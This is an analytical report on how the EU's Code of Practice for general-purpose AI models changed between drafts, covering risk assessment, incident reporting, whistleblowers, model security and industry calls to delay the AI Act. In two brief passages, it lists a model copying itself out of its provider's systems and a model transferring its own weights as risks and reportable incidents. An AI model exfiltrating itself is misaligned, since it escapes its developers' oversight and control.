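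Making a risk optional affected other parts of the draft too. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. Providers could also refuse to give companies building on their models information about optional risks that the providers had not selected.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, called the optional treatment of fundamental rights "unacceptable" and said the change contradicted Article 56(4) of the Act. That paragraph gives the complaint weak support because it covers a code's objectives, its commitments and the interests of affected people, not which risks are systemic. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 would have been a stronger basis.

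The Ada Lovelace Institute was less hostile. It regretted that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and thought the safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft", but it still considered the text significant progress.

### Searching for risks beyond the four

The final Code responds to this criticism with a procedure instead of a longer mandatory list. Signatories must assess the four named risks, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a "mandatory floor", and must also search for others in three steps:

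1. The provider compiles a list of risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It takes into account what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk has three "essential characteristics", which come from the Act's definition: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale.
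3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, and assesses those in the same way as the four named ones.

When compiling the list, signatories "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment. The examples also include public mental health and the concentration of power, neither of which the second draft named. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that providers must examine a model's capabilities, its tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, and the circumstances of its use, such as how many people use it.

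The final text restores much of what was lost in the third draft. Providers can no longer treat risks to fundamental rights as optional and must at least consider them. For privacy and most other rights, the final text is close to the second draft, which also committed signatories to considering these risks without presuming that they were systemic. The final text is less strict than the second draft on discrimination, which every signatory previously had to assess. A provider can now consider that risk and conclude that it is not systemic.

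The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities makes that conclusion fairly easy to reach. Suppose a provider finds that its new flagship model gives worse advice to people who write in a minority dialect. If its older and weaker models did the same, the provider can argue that the problem is not specific to advanced capabilities, however many people it affects. That argument is much harder to sustain if tests show the bias growing as models improve, as in the research CDT cited. The Code lists increasing with capability and increasing with reach as "contributing" characteristics of a risk, so the provider would have to consider both, but neither can replace the essential characteristic of being specific to high-impact capabilities.

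The chapter limits how narrowly providers can read the appendix on risks. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm would be. But the vague wording that Bitkom criticised can help a reluctant provider as well as burden a careful one, since each must decide when it has searched enough for risks.

### The July letter

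Several of the March signatories were still dissatisfied with the final text. In a July 2025 letter, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, joined by the Irish member Michael McNamara, complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened the assessment and mitigation of risks. According to Andrews, Voss said the group still believed the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. The members asked how the Commission could have respected due process when it had not consulted Parliament on the changes, even though most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

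Benifei was more positive in a separate statement. He said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code". The two positions are compatible because the new search procedure addressed part of the March complaint, but its effect depends on providers' own decisions.

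The AI Office can check those decisions because the Model Report documents how the provider identified its model's risks. Providers have to publish at most a summary of that report, so the public usually cannot check them. CSET pointed out that even a summary is not required for a model no riskier than those already on the EU market. A company could therefore consider discrimination, decide that it was not a systemic risk, and release the model without the people affected ever learning its reasons.

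## Reporting, security and staff protection

Providers judge for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release, so the AI Office depends heavily on what they record and report. Companies criticized many of the recording and reporting duties as paperwork or as too detailed. The drafters cut several of these duties in the third draft, then restored some in the final text.

### Key performance indicators

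The second draft's KPIs were meant to show whether a company had carried out a measure. According to the opening pages of the draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs also considered using KPIs in conditional rules. If tests showed that a model had a particular dangerous capability, the provider would add specific safeguards, and KPIs would track them.

Some key performance indicators (KPIs) were numerical, such as the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's full abilities. Others were organisational, such as having a Chief Risk Officer and six-monthly reviews. Some participants found the rules on internal responsibility too prescriptive. In their notes to the third draft, the chairs attributed this partly to people reading the KPIs as compulsory, "which was not our intention". The misreading was understandable, since companies tend to treat any measure of compliance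 as a requirement.

Companies had complained that the KPIs were too rigid, but the drafters also removed them because they thought many were too easy to satisfy. In their notes on six risk analysis measures, in the version published by the European Commission, the drafters wrote that the KPIs were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the target without achieving its purpose. A target for engineering hours, for example, rewards slow work as much as careful work. The drafters also thought that counting hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either".

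Without KPIs, the AI Office has fewer figures for comparing companies. The European Commission's third draft also dropped a requirement that providers define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", because it conflicted with providers' freedom to define tiers differently. The office must now compare written explanations instead. The chairs tried to compensate by sharpening the reporting commitments, as they explained in the draft's introduction.

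The final chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, keeps the Chief Risk Officer as an example. It defines a proper division of responsibility partly by having an executive, "e.g. a Chief Risk Officer", who supports and monitors risk management without also running research or product development. This keeps the purpose of the indicator, which was to prevent the people under pressure to release a model from being the only ones who judge its safety.

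Many participants had asked which existing standards they could use to show compliance. The third draft allowed several, including ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, but the final text mentions only that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards".

### Checking the Framework

A Framework works only if it suits the models a company is building and the company follows it. The second draft therefore called for assessments of both adequacy and adherence. Providers told the drafters that these assessments would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. They objected most to the adherence assessment, and wanted to assess after important changes instead of at fixed intervals.

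The third draft dropped the separate adherence assessment. A provider would still report whether it had followed its Framework for a particular model, but only when it updated that model's report. Its yearly assessment of the Framework would consider whether there was "strong reason to believe" that it would follow the Framework over the next 12 months. A provider could answer yes without examining what it had done in the past year.

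The final text closes that gap by requiring signatories to assess both the Framework's adequacy and their adherence to it every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that either has been materially undermined. They must list any instances in which they did not follow the Framework, explain why, and plan a remedy if it could happen again. This assessment is more thorough than the third draft's, and happens half as often as the six-monthly reports that Microsoft had criticised.

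The AI Office may see less of the result, though. Under the third draft, providers would have sent each completed adequacy assessment to the AI Office and to their own supervisory board within five business days. The final text sets a five-day deadline for sending the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but does not mention the assessment. The office can request records of key decisions. A company that discovers it has broken its own policy must record the breach, but has no express duty to report it unprompted.

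### An early look at new models

The third draft also introduced a separate adequacy assessment for each new model. The provider would send it to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying the office that the model had met, or would meet, the conditions for systemic risk. The assessment would describe the provider's plans for developing the model, the capabilities it expected, the risks it had identified, and the tests and safeguards it planned.

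The assessment also covered risks that can arise before release. The draft's examples included security too weak for the expected model, a model able to copy itself out of the provider's systems, and AI that made the provider's researchers five times as productive. If such risks were significant, the provider would update the assessment at set milestones during development, but no more than once every 12 weeks.

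Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* objected that such an early assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture of model reliability". Microsoft is right that nobody can report final test results for an unfinished model, but the assessment asked for forecasts, plans and whatever results were available. Some precautions also cannot wait for final results. The drafters noted that certain safeguards, particularly for security, can take up to a year to put in place.

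The final chapter has no model-specific adequacy assessment. Providers still have to run lighter tests during development, at points they define in advance. They must have an approved Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The Framework still includes forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers, and the Model Report outlines development plans for the next six months.

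These changes spare companies a document that overlapped with others, and most of the underlying safety work remains. But the AI Office loses a routine account of an individual model's risks during development, since the Model Report normally arrives when the model is about to go on sale. The final text also omits a request that providers consider notifying the office about powerful models they use heavily in-house but do not plan to sell in the EU.

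### Model Reports

In its Model Report, a provider must justify releasing the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can check these conditions later. For example, if the justification depends on a safeguard that hackers learn to bypass, the provider has to revisit the justification.

The rules on how often providers should update the reports changed twice. Many participants understood the second draft to require an update at least every six months. The third draft required one only when a material change undermined the provider's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The final text keeps that trigger but brings back the six-month update for each provider's most capable models.

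A provider can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if the provider will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. These exceptions remove most of the pointless paperwork that companies had feared. The remaining updates cover powerful models that have changed since the last report, for which an old assessment is most likely to be misleading.

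The final text also gave companies a grace period of 15 business days for the full report. In the meantime, they must send an interim report with their reasons for the release and any information about major changes in the wider risks, such as a new way of making models more capable. The AI Office therefore still receives the main argument promptly, but may wait three weeks for the test results behind it.

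Providers have less flexibility when they deliberately change a model already on the market. If the change materially undermines their case for the model's safety, they must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before they release the new version. For a company that updates its models often, this requirement could cause more delay than the scheduled reports. Without it, however, a provider could have a model with limited abilities assessed, release it, and then add dangerous abilities without reassessing it.

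The drafters also replaced some elaborate requirements with simpler ones. The third draft expected evaluation results to meet the standard of a major machine learning conference or a leading scientific journal, and it required larger providers to explain why each test was valid and state of the art. The final text requires tests to be accurate, relevant to conditions outside the laboratory, and reproducible. It also adds a requirement to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let officials see what a model did instead of relying on a general assurance of scientific quality.

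Providers may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it, not to protect trade secrets. The office must keep the contents confidential. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail to the extent that their size makes this necessary.

### Serious incidents and near misses

Incident reports tell the regulator when a model has contributed to serious harm, so that it can act and other companies can avoid the same failure. This duty met little opposition in principle. The drafters recorded "broad-based agreement" that it was important, and participants wanted clearer deadlines. The drafters adapted the AI Act's existing rules for high-risk systems and set different time limits for different kinds of harm. In the final version, the initial report is due within:

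- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or their transfer by the model itself
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident, and allows for exceptional circumstances. This report covers the basic facts. The company then adds information at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

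Participants also asked for some duties to be stricter. They thought the second draft's 12-month retention period for incident records was too short. The drafters raised it to 36 months in the third draft and to five years in the final text.

Near misses were more controversial. The final glossary defines one as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Suppose a model gives an engineer a command that would have shut down a power station, and a colleague notices in time. Nobody is harmed, but the same mistake could cause harm elsewhere. Near misses are useful to a regulator because they can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone.

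Microsoft asked the drafters to make all reporting beyond "confirmed serious incidents" voluntary. It argued that the scope of near misses was unclear, that the Act did not cover them, and that companies needed their limited staff for real incidents. The first point was fair, because the third draft's glossary did not define "near miss". But under that draft, companies would report known near misses only as part of the report on a similar serious incident that had followed.

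The final text still requires signatories to report patterns that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". This information is not due in the initial report, so it does not take staff away from the first days of the response. The Act requires companies to report relevant information about serious incidents, which earlier warnings of the same failure clearly are. A company may also have to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report after a near miss.

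The final text moved further from Microsoft's position on confirmed incidents. For every category of harm, a company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. A two-day deadline would not work if companies could wait for certainty, because establishing what a model contributed to a failure can take much longer.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats to relevant parties. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that such disclosure would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought disclosure technically feasible. These figures are expert opinion, and technical feasibility does not show how much staff time the reports would take.

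### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the first to know that a company has hidden a bad test result or ignored its own safety policy. The AI Office relies on reports that companies write about themselves, so workers who can safely contradict those reports are an important check. In the same survey, between 66% and 75% of experts agreed that whistleblower protection would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 99% thought it was technically feasible.

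The second draft contained a commitment on "whistleblowing protections", which summarised duties from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, such as secure internal channels for reports, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. Some participants objected that a second version of the rules could differ from the directive and create legal confusion. Small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep the reference.

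The third draft moved the directive to an explanatory passage and added a narrower commitment. Signatories would promise not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. They would also remind staff once a year of an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The drafters added what they called a "modest non-retaliation requirement" partly because participants had pointed out that the directive did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees.

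Removing the summary of the directive made little difference, since companies covered by the directive had to obey it anyway. The loss of a separate commitment on retaliation in the final text was more serious. Refraining from retaliation is now one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", as is telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy, and the list is joined by "and/or". A signatory must promote a healthy risk culture, but could argue that it does so in other ways.

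The example names dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and a hostile workplace as forms of retaliation. It is more detailed than the commitment it replaced, but workers can rely on it less. The whistleblower directive and national laws still apply, so the change matters most to people those laws do not cover. These may include staff outside the EU, where several of the largest providers do most of their work. The third draft's promise to "any worker" had no geographical limit, and keeping it would have required very little paperwork.

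### Public summaries

Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outside researchers, customers and the public depend on what companies publish. According to the third draft, publication would increase public awareness of a model's risks, improve preparation for them and raise the chance of detecting them.

The second draft required signatories to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, with sensitive parts removed. The drafters said this was already common practice in the industry, but in the third draft they limited the requirement, "to better align with the AI Act", to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could meet the commitment by publishing its Framework and a summary of each Model Report that covered its testing methods and results, safeguards, and reasons for releasing the model.

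The final chapter keeps that condition but reduces what companies have to publish. A summary of the Framework is now enough, and the summary of a Model Report does not have to explain the testing methods or the decision to release the model.

This supports what members of the European Parliament complained about in July 2025, that late changes had removed transparency measures. The drafters had a legal reason for the condition, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks but contains no general duty to inform the public about them. Still, if most companies already published such documents, the second draft's commitment would have added little work and would mainly have stopped them from publishing less in future.

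### Security against theft

The Act requires adequate cybersecurity because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the provider's supervision or safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and suspensions of abusive users. The provider also cannot recall the stolen copy.

Participants criticised the second draft for prescribing particular security measures. In the third, the drafters instead set a security goal, using the SL1 to SL5 scale from the American research organisation RAND. Signatories would meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", which meant stopping insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Specific measures, such as encryption and background checks, became examples. A company that could foresee attacks by the more capable groups in RAND's next category, which includes many state-sponsored hackers, would move towards SL4.

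The final chapter no longer sets a RAND level. Each signatory defines its own "Security Goal" by naming the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The concession is smaller than it looks, because the goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines such external threats as attacks comparable to what ten experienced professionals could carry out with several months, up to €1 million and substantial existing hacking infrastructure, but no prior access to the company.

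That definition closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop. The minimum therefore stayed roughly the same, although the SL3 label disappeared. The final text is also more specific about methods than the third draft, with an appendix that lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, encrypted storage and a register of every copy of the weights. A company may use alternatives, but must achieve the same objectives and justify the choice in its Model Report.

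The final Code kept a minimum security level but dropped the commitment to move towards SL4. Signatories must instead consider "other expected threat actors", but the Code does not state how much protection against them is required. There was a practical case for this change, since an illustration in the third draft stated that security measures meeting SL4 did "not yet exist". However, states have the most reason to steal the most capable models.

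The third draft also protected "associated assets", such as training code, data and research insights, which a rival could use to build a similar model without taking the weights. The specific protections in the final appendix focus on the weights. The security commitment exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from them.

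### One company's requests

Microsoft's paper on the third draft makes nine recommendations about systemic-risk models, which the table compares with the final chapter. "Granted" means the final text does what Microsoft asked, and "partly granted" means it does some of it. "Refused" means the final text keeps the main duty Microsoft wanted to remove or make optional.

| Request | Final chapter | Outcome |
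|---|---|---|
| Simplify the text and merge overlapping commitments | Ten commitments instead of 16, but risk analysis, safety and security remain separate | Partly granted |
| Make external assessment optional | Still required before release, with two exemptions | Refused |
| Remove model-specific adequacy assessments and move useful parts elsewhere | Removed, with forecasts in the Framework and plans in the Model Report | Granted |
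| Remove detailed credentials for internal evaluators | Credentials are only "indicative", but teams must combine technical and subject expertise | Partly granted |
| Treat the systems built on a model as optional context | Tests must match the model's expected use, including planned products | Refused |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Still mandatory, with a new definition | Refused |
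| Leave methods of monitoring after release to the provider | More choice of methods, but providers must monitor the model in their own products | Partly granted |
| Limit tests in several languages to those the provider claims to support | No specific rule on languages | Granted |
| Make reporting of near misses voluntary | Still part of serious incident reports, but aggregate data is acceptable | Refused |

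The rule on evaluators' credentials was already fairly flexible in the third draft. A PhD was one of several ways to show relevant experience, and three years of work in the field was another, but several members of each team had to meet at least one of the criteria. The final text makes the whole list indicative and accepts equivalent experience where a field is too new for anyone to have worked in it for three years. This addresses Microsoft's concern about excluding good evaluators with unusual backgrounds, while still requiring each team to understand both the model and the danger it is testing for.

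The third draft's monitoring provisions specifically directed providers to collect information about customers who broke a model's terms of use. The final text lists this as one possible method. It also drops a commitment to make "best efforts" to obtain information from licensees and other companies using the model when the provider's own methods were not enough. A provider that sells mainly through other companies may therefore know less about what its model does in practice.

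The change on languages went beyond what Microsoft had requested. The third draft gave, as an example of good practice, "best efforts" to test multilingual models in all major European languages and any others they supported. It noted that English might be best for some tests, such as those of programming ability. Microsoft replied that suitable tests and data were scarce in many languages and proposed a narrower rule, but the final text includes neither the draft's example nor Microsoft's rule.

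This leaves a possible gap, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The AI Office could still argue that a model sold to Polish or Greek customers needs tests in their languages, since signatories' tests must match the expected conditions of use. Signatories must also draw out a model's abilities as fully as a likely attacker could, and an attacker can switch languages. But these general duties give a provider more room to disagree than an explicit rule would.

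A match in the table shows that Microsoft and the drafters reached the same outcome, but it does not prove that Microsoft caused it. On adequacy assessments, the drafters wrote in March that they expected to "further streamline these processes", before Microsoft sent its paper to the German government in April. Other organisations had made some of the same requests. For example, eco had made the one about evaluators' qualifications. The drafters explained many of the third draft's changes in notes after each commitment, but they included no such notes in the final chapter, so they gave no reason there for dropping the language rule or the separate commitment on retaliation.

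## The July 2025 letter asking to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Commission published the final Code, the leaders of several dozen European companies asked it to postpone the duties that the Code explains. Their open letter, "Stop the Clock", was mainly about timing and dealt only briefly with the Code.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, organised the letter. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral, leads the initiative.

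### What the executives asked for

The executives addressed the letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and commissioners Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. They argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" endangered European AI companies and made it harder for other industries to use AI on the scale that global competition required. They asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

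The executives wanted the pause to allow "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". Late guidance is a reason to give companies more time to comply, but it does not by itself justify changing the rules. The executives mentioned "detailed proposals" for simplification but did not include them, name a measure they wanted to change, or estimate any costs.

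The companies mentioned the Code only once in the letter, to point out that the Commission had yet to release it. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that they also argued the Code went beyond the law. Trade associations had made that argument for months, but it does not appear in the published letter.

### Counting the signatories

News reports gave different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) reported that the Financial Times had obtained a copy of the letter and counted 44 companies. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* counted 46 executives, and Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, counted 49 business leaders. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 names, and the initiative's website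 later listed 58.

The reported totals most likely differ because more people signed over time and reporters counted differently. Of the 50 names, 46 were companies and four were associations or the initiative itself. Six more companies and two more associations had joined by the time the list reached 58.

Neither Alphabet nor Meta is on either list. The confusion probably began with reports that combined several campaigns. Reuters' *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) correctly reported that "groups representing" Alphabet and Meta had asked for a delay, as had European companies such as Mistral and ASML. CADE's *EU rejects delay for AI Act rollout* then described lobbying by "over a hundred tech firms", including all four. Jackson's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* (2025) reported that the American companies' request had come through CCIA Europe, which published its own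 letter on 26 June.

Jackson also named SAP and Spotify among the companies behind the executives' letter. Both belonged to the initiative, but neither signed the letter. Kroet listed Siemens in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company.

### Who would have benefited

Most of the signatories did not develop general-purpose models. The table sorts the 58 names by main business. The two middle groups overlap somewhat, so their numbers are approximate.

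| Type of signatory | Number | Rules most likely to affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of broad generative models: Mistral, Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs | 3 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| Technology companies that sell AI products or more specialised models, such as Celonis, Parloa and Owkin | About 22 | High-risk rules for some products, and model duties for some companies that modify a model |
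| Companies that mainly use AI or build it into other goods and services, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour | About 27 | High-risk rules for some uses and products |
| Associations and the initiative itself | 6 | None directly |

Mistral develops large language models and clearly belongs in the first group. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, could also belong there. Under the Commission's guidelines, published two weeks after the letter, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A few others, such as the photo-editing company Photoroom, have also trained image models, so the first group could be slightly larger.

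Only Mistral was likely to have models near the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter concerned at most one or two of the 52 companies on the later list.

Pausing the duties on models would have had a drawback for many of the other signatories, because it would have delayed the information that providers owe to companies building on their models.

But they had another reason to support the pause. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, which makes software for online marketplaces, feared that American developers would withdraw their models from Europe if the EU regulated too heavily. European companies would have to work with weaker models, he said in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Apple, Google and Meta had already delayed or cancelled some AI products in the EU, according to Jackson. But those decisions came before the Act's duties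 on models applied, so other EU laws probably played a part.

Weber was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". His main objections were that nobody had defined how much a company could change an AI system before becoming its provider, and that 27 national regulators might interpret the Act differently. Neither problem had much to do with the Code, because its chapters are for model providers, which the Commission supervises centrally.

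### Mistral's position

Arthur Mensch signed the letter for Mistral, and the company later signed the Code. The two decisions are compatible, because a company can ask for a later deadline and, if it does not get one, choose the compliance route the regulator has already approved.

A delay would also have helped Mistral more than its largest American competitors, which have more lawyers and safety staff. But Mistral, the letter's signatory most likely to be subject to the whole Code, signed the Code within weeks, which makes it harder to read the letter as evidence that the Code was unworkable.

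### The startup letter

Another group had published a similar appeal three days earlier. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, began drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), nearly 30 founders and investors supported it, including Anton Osika of the software startup Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia, and the investor Harry Stebbings.

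The group wanted a pause until the law was clear, rather than for a fixed two years, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Like the executives, they cited the Code's delay. They argued that a "well-calibrated pause" would avoid "a rushed ticking time bomb". The navigation company TomTom signed the executives' letter, and Quinn also listed it among the startup letter's supporters.

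Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, thought large companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff while startups could not. Her concern is fair for the Act in general, but less so for the systemic risk rules, which few startups face.

Alexandru Voica of Synthesia warned that each member state would have to "interpret and enforce divergent rules" without a common baseline. His warning applies to high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise, but not to general-purpose models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules for them.

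### Late guidance on models

Both groups argued that companies could not comply with rules that nobody had explained. For general-purpose models, this complaint was reasonable in early July, because the Code was two months late and the duties would begin in 30 days. Some of the work, particularly on security, also takes a long time.

The Code was nearly finished when the executives published their letter on 3 July. According to Sifted, EU representatives had presented a final draft to model providers the day before. The Commission released the final text on 10 July.

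Enforcement began only in August 2026, so model providers had almost 13 months between the Code's publication and the first possible fine. They were still legally bound by the duties during that time, and customers could ask whether they complied, so the year without enforcement did not amount to a postponement. Even so, the two-year pause the letter requested was out of proportion to the ten-week delay in publishing the Code. It would have let companies release new models until August 2027 without assessing their systemic risks under the Act.

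### Late standards for high-risk systems

The argument was much stronger for high-risk systems. For example, the Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not say how accurate a tool for ranking job applicants must be. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into specifications and tests. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) called these standards the "cornerstone" of complying with the Act efficiently. Kilian later signed the executives' letter for the German AI Association, so he was not neutral, but the standards bodies' own timetable supports his concern.

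The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the two main European bodies responsible. The first deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The Commission then moved it to August 2026, the month most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The timeline projected delivery in the second half of 2026. The delay was already public when the letter appeared, since Euronews had reported in April 2025 that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

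Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a group working on AI standards, described disputes over working methods, participation and governance, and stressed the size of the task. In October 2025 the standards bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

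After a standard is finished, the European Commission checks whether it reflects the Act. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies could still comply without standards by interpreting the Act themselves, but this would be expensive for a manufacturer that might have to redesign its product once the standards arrived. Some products also need approval from an outside assessment body, and member states were late in designating those bodies, so a company could have been unable to sell such a product legally, however well it had prepared.

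If the standards arrived in late 2026 and companies needed a year to apply them, the rules could reasonably start in late 2027. The two-year delay the executives requested would have moved the start of most high-risk rules to August 2028, leaving several more months for the simplification they also wanted.

### The Commission's refusal

Several governments had already raised the idea of a delay. Poland suggested a possible pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson had called the AI rules "confusing".

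On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the calls for a pause, saying there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause" (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). Parliament and the member states had written the deadlines into law, and the Commission had to enforce them.

The executives wanted the Commission to propose an amendment to the Act. The Commission had the power to do this, although it could not suspend the Act by itself.

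Regnier did say that signatories might not have to apply the Code until the end of 2025. He had said the Commission would present the Code itself within days, although some reports took his comment to mean that it might not appear until the end of the year. The later promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith for a year gave them something close to the grace period he had ruled out.

Regnier was less definite about high-risk systems. A journalist said Virkkunen had apparently told Politico that the standards would be ready in August, the Commission would then decide on a pause, and companies should have a year to comply once the standards were finished. The journalist added that the standards were not expected until the following summer. Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready".

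Reports differed on what would make Virkkunen consider a pause. *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* (heise online) reported that a pause depended on whether the Code was ready, while RCR Wireless mentioned standards and guidelines. The Code came out a week later, which removed the main reason to delay the rules on models, but the standards were still missing.

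On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose delaying or reopening the Act, according to EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025). Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament who criticised the final Code, thought a delay was acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed.

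### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the delay it had ruled out in July, but only for high-risk systems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) attributed the need for a delay to missing standards and guidance and to the late designation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The high-risk rules would start after a transition period once standards or other support were available, and no later than a set date. The document noted that the duties for general-purpose models already applied, and it listed the Code among the tools that had made the rules clearer.

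Parliament adopted the agreed text of the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. Parliament and the Council set fixed dates for those rules instead of linking their start to the standards.

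| Rules | Original start | With a two-year pause | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | August 2029, if included | 2 August 2028 |

The executives therefore got a delay of 16 months for one group of high-risk systems and 12 months for the other, but none for models. The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they mean the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

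The Commission estimated that its proposal as a whole could save businesses and public administrations between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That reason is hard to accept for the postponement, since the Commission could obviously have compared shorter or longer delays.

The delay will have effects after 2027 because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the AI Omnibus that the exemption also covers new units of the same model. A manufacturer that starts selling a system before the new date can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements.

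The new law increased supervision of model providers in one respect. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law extended the AI Office's powers to certain AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model.

### The dispute over lobbying

In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposal with lobby papers and argued that the Commission had adopted the technology industry's demands. They concluded that a year-long campaign by large technology companies and the Trump administration had "clearly paid off", and warned that companies could sell risky systems for at least another year without the Act's safeguards.

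The Commission's proposed delay most closely matched the request of DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies. DigitalEurope had asked for the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards were published, and the Commission also proposed linking the rules to the standards. If the standards are published in late 2026 as planned, companies will have roughly the year DigitalEurope wanted before the final date for listed uses.

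Industry asked for a delay and received one, but the comparison does not show that lobbying was the cause. The standards were late regardless of what companies said, which left the Commission with a practical problem. Lobbying may have influenced its solution, for example by encouraging it to postpone the rules instead of issuing temporary guidance.

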